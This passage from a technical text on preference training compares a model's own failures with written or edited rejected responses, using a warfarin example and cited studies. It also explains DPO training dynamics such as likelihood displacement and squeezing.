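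Good model-written responses are easy to find if experts have time to approve them. Poor human-written responses are scarce, but damaged copies of expert responses can be used instead because they keep nearly all of the expert's wording. In a reversed pair for the warfarin question, the preferred response would be a model's answer that a pharmacist has approved, and the rejected response would be a pharmacist's answer after an editor has cut the warning.

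## How written failures differ from the model's own

A rejected response can be bad for the intended reason and free of shortcut features, yet still be unlike anything the model would write. Training then discourages a mistake the model would not have made and may not correct the mistakes it does make. The risk depends on how closely the synthetic negatives resemble the model's natural failures, and a developer can measure that resemblance.

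### Five measurements on 200 real failures

Suppose a developer has trained a model with SFT to answer pharmacy questions. Two pharmacists read its answers to held-out questions until they have found 200 failures. If one answer in eight is a failure, they will have to read about 1,600. The developer then picks 200 synthetic negatives, for the same questions where possible, and compares the two sets. In this invented example they differ on every point:

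| Point | Measurement | Real failures | Written failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which errors occur | Share that fit no entry on the list of defects | 14% | 0% |
| How often | Share of responses that are bad | 12.5% of the model's answers | One response in every pair |
| How subtle they are | Share of judgements that call the response correct | 58% | 24% |
| How many occur together | Errors per bad response | 1.9 | 1.0 |
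| How probable the text is | Average log-probability per token | −0.5 | −1.4 |

To compare which errors occur, the pharmacists sort both sets by the list of defects, with an extra class for errors that are not on it. If $p_k$ is the share of error type $k$ among the real failures and $q_k$ its share among the written ones, the distance between the sets is

$$D = \tfrac12 \sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

This distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the sets have no error type in common. Suppose the real failures are 45% omitted warnings, 25% wrong doses, 16% wrong drugs and 14% unlisted errors, and the written ones are 20%, 40%, 40% and 0%, in the same order. The distance is then 0.39, whereas two samples of 200 from the same source would typically differ by about 0.07. The unlisted errors deserve the most attention because a generator working from the list will not produce them on purpose.

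The failure rate of 12.5% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The rate will vary with the kind of question, so the pharmacists should record it for each kind. A bad response in every pair does no harm in itself, but problems can arise when every pair calls for the same correction, as in the tutoring pairs of Petukhova and colleagues, where the student was always wrong. A useful check is to compare the share of pairs whose right answer contains a warning with the share of real questions that need one.

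A panel of judges is a workable way to measure how subtle errors are. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) had GPT models write plausible errors into computer code. They then showed each faulty line to three smaller models, without mentioning that it might be wrong, and asked whether it was correct. They called the share of judges deceived the "fool rate". For pharmacy answers, the developer should mix in good responses. Pharmacists should also judge part of the sample, because a model judge may overlook the same errors as the model in training. With 200 responses in each set, a difference in fool rate of less than about 10 percentage points could be due to chance.

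The pharmacists should note which errors appear together in a response, as well as how many there are. A model that overlooks the patient's warfarin may recommend ibuprofen, suggest a dose and omit the signs of bleeding in the same answer. An editor who reverses only the recommendation in a correct answer may leave in the explanation of the bleeding risk, so the answer contradicts itself. None of the experiments described below isolates the effect of this difference.

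The probability of a text under the model being trained needs no expert time at all. For a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the developer computes

$$\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Over 100 tokens, an average of −1.4 instead of −0.5 makes a text about $10^{39}$ times less probable. For an edited copy, the average says little about the planted error because most of the text is unchanged. The developer should instead look at the changed words. If the model gives "You may" a probability of 0.2 where the expert wrote "Do not", the error is a real risk. At 0.00001, the pair guards against something that the model will hardly ever write.

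### What error detectors learn from artificial errors

Researchers building error detectors met this problem first, because they needed many labelled errors and had few real ones. In 2021 Goyal and Durrett reported that detectors of unfaithful summaries did poorly on real model errors when trained on artificial corruptions. A similar dispute arose in machine translation. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on translation from Sinhala, recounts that in 2021 Zhou and colleagues trained detectors on deliberately corrupted sentences. Two years later, Guerreiro and colleagues objected that such errors differ fundamentally from real ones. The real failures they described include translations that repeat a phrase over and over or have nothing to do with the source, and a program that swaps a few words will not produce either kind.

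Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide current tests of hallucination detection into natural, synthetic and semi-natural ones. In a semi-natural test, the model makes its own errors, but under conditions that provoke them. In PsiloQA, for example, models had to answer questions without the text they needed. Such tests contain too many of the errors that their conditions provoke. Belikova and Rykov warn that a good score on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones, though they infer this from how the tests were built and do not measure the transfer.

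*HalluPeer* (2026) measures how well detectors trained on planted errors find real ones, using false statements in reviews of scientific papers. The researchers had a Qwen model plant errors in reviews, trained detectors on the results, and then tested them on 1,161 genuine reviews from a machine learning conference, in which annotators had found 20 real errors. The best detector found all 20 but also flagged 22.1% of the sound reviews, or about 250, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms was right. With only 20 errors in the sample, its true detection rate could be as low as 86%. The errors were also made by people, not language models. In a separate test, detectors did almost as well on errors planted by Mistral and Llama models as on those planted by Qwen, which suggests that they had not simply learned patterns specific to one generator.

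Some false alarms may come from how often errors appear in the training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) shows that trained detectors tend to reproduce that rate. A detector trained on PsiloQA, where 96% of the training examples contain a hallucination, predicts too many errors in data where they are rare. A detector trained on RAGTruth, where hallucination rates are low, predicts too few. Language models made the errors in both datasets while trying to answer, so using natural failures does not solve this problem. *SHAM-Bench* recommends including enough rare errors while still accounting for the error rate expected in use.

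How false examples are made also affects how subtle they are. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot invented references, GPT-5.1 detected 66% of false references that a language model had generated and 85% of those made by altering real ones. *HALLMARK* also compares synthetic references with real hallucinated ones by title length, number of authors and year, and finds no significant difference for six of nine error types. But it had only about 5 to 20 real examples of each type, and it notes that with so few, the test cannot show whether the two sets are similar or the data are insufficient. A sample of 200 failures has the same weakness for any error type that makes up less than a tenth of it.

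These newer results are somewhat more encouraging than those from 2021, at least for finding errors. Preference training is more demanding because the model has to stop making its own errors, while a detector only has to recognise written ones.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Tajwar and colleagues argued in 2024 for training on a model's own suboptimal responses. One reason to do so is that many errors depend on what the model has just written. If its answer opens with "Ibuprofen is a common choice for back pain", the next sentence will probably give a dose. A rejected response that someone else wrote may not contain that opening, so training may never reach the point where the model goes wrong. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) warns that preference training on curated responses may improve how the model ranks those responses while leaving such errors largely uncorrected.

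*CroCo* (2026) compared on-policy and off-policy preference pairs for training a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters. DPO on pairs of the model's own outputs improved on the starting model in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs from a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, though DPO still did better than SFT on the same off-policy data. The paper attributes the gap to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. The chosen and rejected responses both changed between the two conditions, so the experiment can't show how much the rejected responses mattered.

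Replacing only the rejected response with the model's own made harmful requests succeed more often in the safety experiments of Wang, Chen and colleagues. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) reports a similar problem in teaching models new facts. The researchers first trained each model further on documents containing the facts, then used its own answers as the rejected responses and reference answers as the preferred ones. On one dataset, the rejected answer was longer in at least 98% of pairs, and 2.2 to 3.5 times as long on average. Some rejected answers were also factually correct. In one set of tests, all three models performed worse after ordinary DPO than before it. Natural failures therefore need the same label and style checks as written ones.

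### Changing only the rejected response

In their main test of planted errors, Rao and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with UltraFeedback, keeping the chosen responses the same and changing only the source of the rejected ones. One set of rejected responses consisted of ordinary answers from other models, and the other of copies of the chosen answers with errors planted in them. They trained with KTO in both cases. The last two columns below leave out the two TruthfulQA scores.

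| Model | Start | Ordinary answers rejected | Planted errors rejected | Ordinary, without TruthfulQA | Planted, without TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57.3 | 58.4 | 60.9 | 62.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 49.1 | 48.1 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.3 | 65.7 | 70.2 | 68.7 | 72.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 71.3 | 71.5 | 73.3 | 75.8 | 78.3 |

Training on the planted errors gave all four models higher average scores than training on the ordinary answers. For Llama, the whole advantage came from TruthfulQA, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning fell. The ordinary answers were also a weak comparison, because the dataset's developers had picked each one at random from the three that GPT-4 had not ranked first, and some were probably nearly as good as the chosen answer. The model being trained planted the errors in text by other models, so neither set contained its own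 mistakes.

Doubtful labels may explain a similar result in *OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains a model to judge whether an action on a computer screen is correct. It combined 50,000 correct actions with either 50,000 synthetic errors or 50,000 actions that GPT-4o had labelled as wrong. The synthetic errors clearly worked better. Training with GPT-4o's labels made the judge worse than before, which the paper attributes to noise. This was supervised training of a judge, but a wrong label would do similar damage in a preference pair.

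*Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of rejected response, using 10,000 instructions per model. The chosen response was always the reference answer. In one kind of rejected response, GPT-4o inserted hallucinations into that answer. The other kind was the answer that the model in training gave after the researchers added noise to the image, which makes its errors semi-natural. In the results below, completeness is the percentage of reference statements that the output contains, and contradiction is the percentage that it contradicts.

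| Measure | LLaVA-Med: GPT-4o's errors | LLaVA-Med: own answers | HuatuoGPT: GPT-4o's errors | HuatuoGPT: own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 41.3 | 39.0 | 53.2 | 51.1 |
| Captions: completeness | 12.2 | 9.8 | 21.5 | 20.8 |
| Captions: contradiction (lower is better) | 13.9 | 11.6 | 26.9 | 25.9 |
| X-ray reports: completeness | 11.0 | 17.7 | 22.3 | 22.5 |
| X-ray reports: contradiction (lower is better) | 12.4 | 12.0 | 22.9 | 25.1 |

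As rejected responses, GPT-4o's errors and the models' own answers each did better in five of the ten comparisons. With both models, GPT-4o's errors led to more correct answers and more complete captions, while the models' own answers led to fewer contradictions in captions and more complete reports. Several differences are too small to mean much. The paper describes no check that an answer to a noisy image was wrong.

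Kim and colleagues then read what the trained models had written and found four recurring ways of misreading an image. They built new pairs to target these errors, changing keywords in the text and retrieving similar but wrong images. On medical questions, training on these pairs gave results 3.6% better than the best of the nine earlier methods. Because the images changed as well as the text, the gain can't be attributed to the text alone. Still, it suggests that written failures work better when they copy observed mistakes.

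The subtlety of the errors affected accuracy in a mathematics experiment from *Cross-Behavior Policy Optimization* (2026), which used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The researchers kept two correct solutions per problem and varied the wrong ones. Adding one wrong solution raised average accuracy by 1.40 points, but adding a second lowered it by 0.45. Nearly correct solutions raised accuracy by 2.02 points, while clearly invalid ones lowered it by 0.52. The gap was wider for the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts, which rose by 3.92 points with nearly correct solutions and fell by 4.03 with clearly invalid ones.

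In one test outside specialised fields, ordinary DPO worked better with rejected responses written by people than with ones written by a language model. The models in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) learned to write book reviews in the style of a particular customer. Ordinary DPO scored 0.360 for word overlap with that customer's own reviews when the rejected responses were other customers' reviews, and 0.332 when they were model-written. Some other training methods did better with the model-written reviews. The other customers' reviews were competent, so this is evidence about imitating a style more than about avoiding mistakes.

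None of these experiments pairs an expert's response with the trained model's unaltered failures in one run and with written failures in another. The two directions that Mishra and colleagues tried on clinical summaries differed in both the preferred and the dispreferred response. In specialised fields, the evidence for choosing between natural and written failures is therefore indirect.

### Ultrasound reports, cancer trials and complaints

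Several systems use natural failures without comparing them with written ones. Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to expand a doctor's spoken notes, such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1", into a full report. They built the preference pairs in three steps:

1. After SFT on 21,540 pairs of notes and reports, the model wrote a report for every set of notes.
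2. A judge model scored each report from 1 to 5 for accuracy and completeness.
3. Any report that scored below 3 on either measure became a rejected response, with the original report as the chosen one.

This gave 1,804 pairs, from about 8% of the notes. Hao and colleagues found that the set was rich in rare diseases and ambiguous cases, because the model already handled the simple ones. In one example of the errors they wanted to catch, the notes mention an enlarged gallbladder, gallstones and a size of 8.6 by 4.6. A doctor can tell from the numbers that this is the gallbladder's size, but the model may attribute it to the stones. Someone planting errors in finished reports could easily overlook this kind of mistake, because it comes from the way doctors abbreviate their notes.

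On 1,311 real examinations, DPO raised the accuracy rating from 4.62 to 4.82 and completeness from 4.78 to 4.82, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Ratings for structure and clarity hardly changed, as expected from pairs selected for errors of accuracy and completeness. But SFT trained on model-written reports, while DPO used the original reports as chosen responses, so part of the gain may come from better chosen responses. The study did not test more SFT on the original reports.

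*Enhancing biomarker based oncology trial matching using large language models* (Alkhoury, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) trains a 7-billion-parameter model to list the genetic markers that a patient must have (inclusion) or must not have (exclusion), given the description of a cancer trial. The chosen lists came from human annotation, and the rejected lists were always the model's own output. The paper describes no check that this output was wrong, whereas a judge looked for errors in the ultrasound reports. The scores below, on 50 test trials, are F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding every marker.

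| Model | Inclusion | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| DPO on 92 annotated trials | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| DPO on 156 trials, including some invented by GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

Alkhoury and colleagues attribute the first decline to the small number of examples. Another possible cause is that training pushed the model away from correct answers, since it was already almost perfect on inclusion and many of the rejected lists were probably right about it. GPT-4 had invented additional trials and their correct lists before the later improvement, but the rejected responses still came from the model, so the improvement is not evidence about written failures.

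Once a system is in use, its users can point out failures. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to search 148,715 conversations between people and ChatGPT for signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request to revise the reply, and found them in 13,582 conversations. The reply that prompted the complaint became the rejected response. GPT-4o then summarised what the user wanted and wrote a better reply, which became the chosen response. GPT-4o's agreement with human annotators on dissatisfaction was moderate, with a kappa of 0.50.

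A second version of the dataset was on-policy. The model in training wrote both responses, with the summary of the user's wishes as an instruction for the chosen one. These are length-controlled scores on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Start | Complaints, GPT-4o's replies chosen | Complaints, on-policy | UltraFeedback prompts, GPT-4o wrote both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 29.0 | 32.5 |
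| Llama 3 | 22.9 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 32.2 |
| Qwen 2 | 28.7 | 39.4 | 42.6 | 40.6 |

The on-policy version did better for only one of the three models. Again, both the chosen and rejected responses changed, and the smaller models were much worse than GPT-4o at writing what the user had asked for, so their chosen responses were probably weaker. In the last column, ordinary pairs without any complaints did nearly as well on this general test.

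Shi and colleagues acknowledge that people give feedback more readily when they are dissatisfied. In specialised fields, a worse bias is that people complain only about failures they notice. A patient wrongly told that ibuprofen is safe at the packet dose will probably thank the model. Complaints can reveal replies that are cold, vague or irrelevant, but a developer still needs experts to find the dangerous ones.

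### Real errors first, written ones where none fit

*Overlap, Unique and Conflict* combines the two sources by a fixed rule. In the task, a model reads two accounts of the same event and extracts the clauses that agree, those that conflict, and those found in only one account. The researchers first ran a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and sorted its errors into three types. An omission leaves out correct items, a false positive adds wrong ones, and a replacement swaps correct items for wrong ones.

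They also limited how far the length of a rejected list could differ from that of the correct one. For omissions and false positives, the number of items could differ by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max\big(1, \operatorname{round}(0.25\,|G|)\big)$$

where $|G|$ is the number of items in the correct list. An average list of agreements has about 8 items, so a rejected list could be 2 longer or shorter. Replacements keep the length about the same. The researchers made them the most common type, at 45% to 55% of the pairs depending on the task, so that the model could not learn to prefer longer or shorter lists.

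When the small model had made no suitable error, a program altered the correct list. It took wrong items from the same two accounts, which made them plausible. A false "conflict", for example, could be two clauses that agree about the same fact. If the planned type of error was impossible for a list, the program made a replacement instead. If that also failed, the researchers dropped the example.

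This careful construction did not make DPO competitive. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, these were the F1 scores in percent:

| Training | Agreements | Conflicts | Only in first account | Only in second account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (best prompt) | 40.7 | 22.7 | 63.7 | 64.5 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 18.6 | 65.8 | 67.2 |
| SFT | 60.0 | 50.8 | 79.3 | 81.5 |

The paper suggests that the two lists in a pair often differ in only a few items, which gives DPO a weak signal. The models may also have lacked the task knowledge needed to benefit from contrasts. The study compares DPO with SFT as alternatives, so it does not show what the pairs would add after SFT. It also does not separate pairs with real errors from those with written ones. Its rule for filling gaps is useful, but the results do not show that mixing the two helps. The real errors also came from a much weaker model, and an 8-billion-parameter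 model may fail in other ways.

### The case for written failures

Natural failures have the advantage that the model really makes them, but collecting them can be impractical. If a model calls a dangerous drug combination safe once in 5,000 answers, finding 100 examples means checking about 500,000 answers. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026), which describes a test for hallucination detectors, gives similar reasons for planting errors: real hallucinations are infrequent and unpredictable, differ between models, and are expensive to label. With a planted error, the developer also knows exactly which words are wrong.

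A developer can write failures before anyone has used the system. Internal testing can also supply natural failures at that stage, but only those that the test questions provoke. If a developer learns about a rare failure from complaints or incident reports, somebody has already received the bad answer.

Written failures also keep more of their value when the model changes. Natural failures come from one version of one model, and many of them may no longer occur after an upgrade. Written failures describe errors that no model should make, such as telling a patient on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe. A preference pair that rejects this answer remains correct after an upgrade, although it may become unnecessary.

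Rare and dangerous cases are the hardest to write well. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that a generator has seen the fewest examples of these cases, so it tends to fall back on stereotypes or leave things out. The survey adds that testing on more synthetic data cannot reveal this problem, and recommends training on synthetic text and testing on real text. It is therefore worth having experts write or correct a few examples of each rare failure for the generator to follow.

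### When to mix and when to refresh

For common errors, the developer can usually use the model's own failures, once someone has confirmed that they are failures. For severe but very rare errors, the developer will have to write most of the examples. Suppose the developer needs 100 pairs on dangerous drug combinations and the pharmacists have found only three real cases. The developer can use those three as patterns for the other 97, changing the drugs but keeping the model's phrasing and the reasoning that led to the mistake.

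Mixing also helps when the model answers well. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues could get a pair from every question by inserting an error wherever the model's own answer was right.

A mixed set can create a new shortcut if the source of a rejected response reveals its type of error. If all the omissions are natural and all the dangerous combinations are written, the model may learn to avoid the generator's style instead of the dangerous advice. Each important error type should therefore include examples from both sources where possible. The developer should also keep some of the 200 real failures out of training and away from the generator, and use them for testing.

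Preference training changes the model, so the pairs become out of date. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, found that repeatedly reusing old negative examples can turn useful feedback into a harmful, self-reinforcing push. It also found that some examples far from the current model still point towards improvement, so distance alone is not enough to identify those that are no longer useful.

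After each round of training, and whenever the underlying model changes, a developer can start with the measurement that takes the least work, using a program to recompute the probability of every rejected response. If most have become very improbable, or if the model is new, experts read another sample of its answers and repeat the other four measurements. The developer can then remove pairs for common errors that have disappeared, and should add pairs for new errors. Pairs for rare, severe errors should stay longer, because even a sample of 200 failures may contain none of them by chance. To check whether the model still makes these errors, the developer can write new prompts that invite them.

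## What training on the pairs does to the model

Preference training controls the gap in probability or score between two responses, not the value for either one, so even a carefully checked dataset can harm the model. With DPO, the expert response can become less likely while the loss falls. A reward model can rank nearly every pair correctly and still give its highest scores to text that no expert would accept.

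### How strongly each pair pushes

For one pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

where $m$ is the margin, meaning the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down, and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ makes the push stronger the more wrongly the model ranks the pair:

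| Margin | Weight $\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|
| −3 (ranked wrongly) | 0.95 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.0067 |

Easy negatives soon have little effect. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 5 requires a difference of 50 between the two log-ratios. An absurd rejected response of 100 tokens produces that difference if each of its tokens becomes about 40% less likely. The pair's weight then falls to about a 75th of its original value.

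By contrast, a wrongly labelled pair that the model keeps ranking at a margin of −3 has about 140 times the weight of an easy pair at 5. Late in training, a small share of wrong labels can account for much of the remaining gradient.

Near-miss pairs also keep their weight for a long time, because the two responses differ by only a few words. Suppose the only difference that matters is the word "not". Once training has raised the odds of the right wording over the wrong one 22,000-fold, the log-ratios differ by 10. At $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is only 1, so the pair still has more than half its original weight, although the error has practically disappeared. A larger $\beta$ would reduce the weight of such pairs sooner.

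Rejected responses that are too easy can make a model worse. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *On Synthetic Data Strategies for Domain-Specific Generative Retrieval*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer a search query with keywords that identify the right document. For the rejected responses, they used wrong documents that the model had ranked above the right one, and skipped queries where the right one already came first. Training on these hard negatives improved the rankings, while using randomly chosen documents instead sometimes made them worse.

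### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response from −40 to −45 and that of the rejected response from −60 to −110. The log-ratios are then −5 and −50, so the margin is $0.1 \times (-5 + 50) = 4.5$. The loss falls from 0.693 to 0.011, as it would in a successful run, even though the chosen response has become about 148 times less likely ($e^5 \approx 148$).

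Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as a rewording of the pharmacist's warning, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as telling the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine.

Some displacement is to be expected after SFT. *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a modified DPO loss, repeats an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that if SFT has worked, the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference model. Over such samples, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ equals $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. Any move away from the reference model therefore lowers the log-probability of the chosen responses on average. Real expert responses match the reference model only roughly,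 so their log-probability can also rise.

Razin and colleagues showed that the catastrophic kind can occur even in a tiny experiment. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt, with one token as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Tokens that gained |
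|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |

When the two responses were similar in meaning, tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. This happens because of the vectors that a model uses to score possible next tokens. In a simplified example where "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, each vector is a single number for agreement, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training shifts the model's internal state by the chosen number minus the rejected one, which is $-1 - (-1.5) = 0.5$, a shift towards agreement. Multiplying each number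 by this shift gives the change in score, which is +0.5 for "Yes", −0.5 for "No" and −0.75 for "Never". The score for "No" therefore increases relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the score for "Yes" increases relative to both.

The same thing happened with full responses. Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more often, using pairs of the models' own replies. For more than 70% of the requests, both replies were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%.

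Failed synthetic negatives are therefore more dangerous than they look. When a generator is asked for bad advice but writes an acceptable warning, both responses in the pair are warnings, much like the pairs of refusals. Training on many such pairs could shift probability from warnings towards reassurance.

To find the pairs that cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived a score called CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal states at each token of the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. Then

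$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \|H_w\|^2$$

The score is 0 for identical responses and usually well below 0 for very different ones. In UltraFeedback, the likelihood of the chosen responses fell more after training on subsets with higher scores, while the number of word changes between the responses did little to predict the size of the fall. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it.

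### Where the lost probability goes

A model turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one option must raise the probability of others. If an update pushes against option $l$ with strength $\eta$, the score of $l$ falls by $\eta(1-\pi_l)$ and the score of every other option $j$ rises by $\eta\,\pi_j$, so the options that were already likely gain most.

The table below shows the effect of one such push, with $\eta = 2$, on four types of answer for the patient on warfarin. The starting probabilities are invented and describe a model that usually makes the subtle error.

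| Answer type | Before | After a push against C | After a push against D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Correct, in the pharmacist's style | 20% | 13% | 32% |
| B. Correct, in the assistant's usual style | 25% | 18% | 44% |
| C. Blatant error ("take as much as you like") | 1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| D. Subtle error ("fine at the packet dose") | 54% | 69% | 23% |

The blatant error started with a probability of only 1%, but training against it raised the probability of the subtle error by 15 percentage points, most of which came from the correct answers. The same training against the subtle error made both kinds of correct answer more likely.

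Ren and Sutherland described this squeezing effect in 2024. In their measurements on small models, the chosen responses, the rejected responses and paraphrases of both all became less likely during DPO. Meanwhile, the log-probability of text made up of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63, and such text can be both repetitive and wrong.

The table leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. If each answer were a single option with its own independent score, the two pushes would cancel on B and D, and A would rise. But real responses diverge after a few words. After that point, no upward push balances the downward push on continuations of the bad answer, and other text is also affected because the model uses the same weights to produce it.

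Off-policy synthetic negatives are vulnerable to squeezing because they often contain words the model would hardly ever write. The push on a token's own score is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. In the earlier comparison of 200 real and 200 written failures, the average log-probabilities were −0.5 and −1.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.61 and 0.25. The written failures would therefore get nearly twice the push per token. Expert responses can also be improbable, and then the model's most probable answer is neither of the two in the pair.

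Saturation limits the damage but does not always prevent it. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images and text, reports that squeezing occurs precisely with easy negatives. The loss on such a pair is small, but the remaining push against the rejected response can still be disproportionately large and noisy.

### Unlikely rejected responses that worked

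In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that less likely rejected responses can be better. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems, first with SFT and then with DPO on 24,248 new problems. They varied only the source of the rejected solutions, each of which failed at least one test, while every chosen solution passed all of its tests.

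Rejected solutions from a smaller model gave better results than the trained model's own failures in all 18 combinations tested. The 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on held-out problems rose from 59.7% to 63.3% when the rejected solutions came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model instead of its own original version. Mixtures of the two sources gave results in between. Smaller models also provided better rejected responses in mathematics.

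To test the effect of a program's probability separately from that of its source, Cai and colleagues drew eight candidate programs per problem from one generator and selected either the more likely or the less likely ones. Both groups passed the same share of tests and had similar lengths. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator, training on the less likely candidates led to a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 61.9% for the more likely ones.

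The paper's explanation is that likely failures often resemble the correct solution too closely. If a program should return the largest number in a list, one that returns the smallest differs from the correct program on the main point. A program that fails only when every number is negative gets the main point right, so training the model away from it also trains the model away from correct code.

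However, the rejected text had to look like code. For three of the four model sizes, meaningless text of the same length did little better than more SFT on the chosen solutions. Programs written for other problems beat meaningless text by up to 1.3 points, and by up to 0.7 even with their tokens shuffled.

These results limit the squeezing argument without refuting it. Training was light, with a single pass of about 95 updates at a low learning rate. The model had also been trained on GPT-4o's solutions beforehand, so its most likely answers probably resembled the chosen ones, and squeezing would have moved probability towards good code. A developer in a specialised field can create similar conditions by running SFT first and checking that the model's most likely answers are acceptable. If the most likely answer is the subtle error, as in the table above, training on unlikely rejected responses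 is much riskier.

### Near-miss pairs and the text they share

An edited copy of an expert response shares most of its tokens with the original, so the upward and downward pushes interfere. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this gradient entanglement. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small DPO step, the changes are approximately

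$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

where $C$ is positive. If the squared lengths of the gradients are 4 and 9 and their inner product is 5, the chosen response changes by $-1C$ and the rejected one by $-4C$. The margin grows by $3C$ even though the chosen response has lost probability.

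Yuan and colleagues worked out how training changes token probabilities when two responses differ in one token. The probabilities of the tokens before the difference don't change, and the correct token at the difference becomes more likely. The shared tokens after it become less likely in the chosen response, and the total drop is larger when the shared ending is longer.

Suppose a discharge summary says "Do not take ibuprofen. Have a blood test on Friday." The rejected copy changes the first sentence to "You may take ibuprofen" but is otherwise identical. If the model gives a word in the second sentence a probability of 0.9 after the correct advice and 0.7 after the wrong advice, training pushes the word's score up in proportion to 0.1 in the first context and down in proportion to 0.3 in the second. Because the two contexts are so similar, much of the downward push carries over to the first,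 and the model becomes less likely to mention the blood test. The proof assumes that shared words are at least as likely after the correct text as after the wrong text, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. The probability of the chosen response rose when it was the single word "Positive", fell when it was "Positive sentiment", and fell further when it was "Positive sentiment based on my judgement".

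Near-miss pairs therefore need checks on the good text around the defect as well as on the defect itself. A developer can reduce the loss by moving the changed sentence towards the end of the response, but should vary its position so that the model does not learn position as a shortcut. Loss functions that count only the changed words, such as FIRE-MPO, or treat them separately, such as SALT, address the problem directly. Filtering by CHES suits these pairs badly because their scores are close to 0, so a strict filter would remove most of the pairs the developer built on purpose.

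### Changing the loss or the data

Most remedies change the loss to penalise drops in the chosen response's probability more heavily. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compares three such losses. The table applies each to the example in which the chosen log-probability fell from −40 to −45. The row for the average over tokens assumes a chosen response of 50 tokens.

| Loss | Before | After |
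|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| DPO plus SFT, summed over tokens, $\alpha = 1$ | 40.69 | 45.01 |
| DPO plus SFT, averaged over tokens, $\alpha = 1$ | 1.49 | 0.91 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 5$ | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| DPO-Positive, $\lambda = 50$ | 0.69 | 20.5 |
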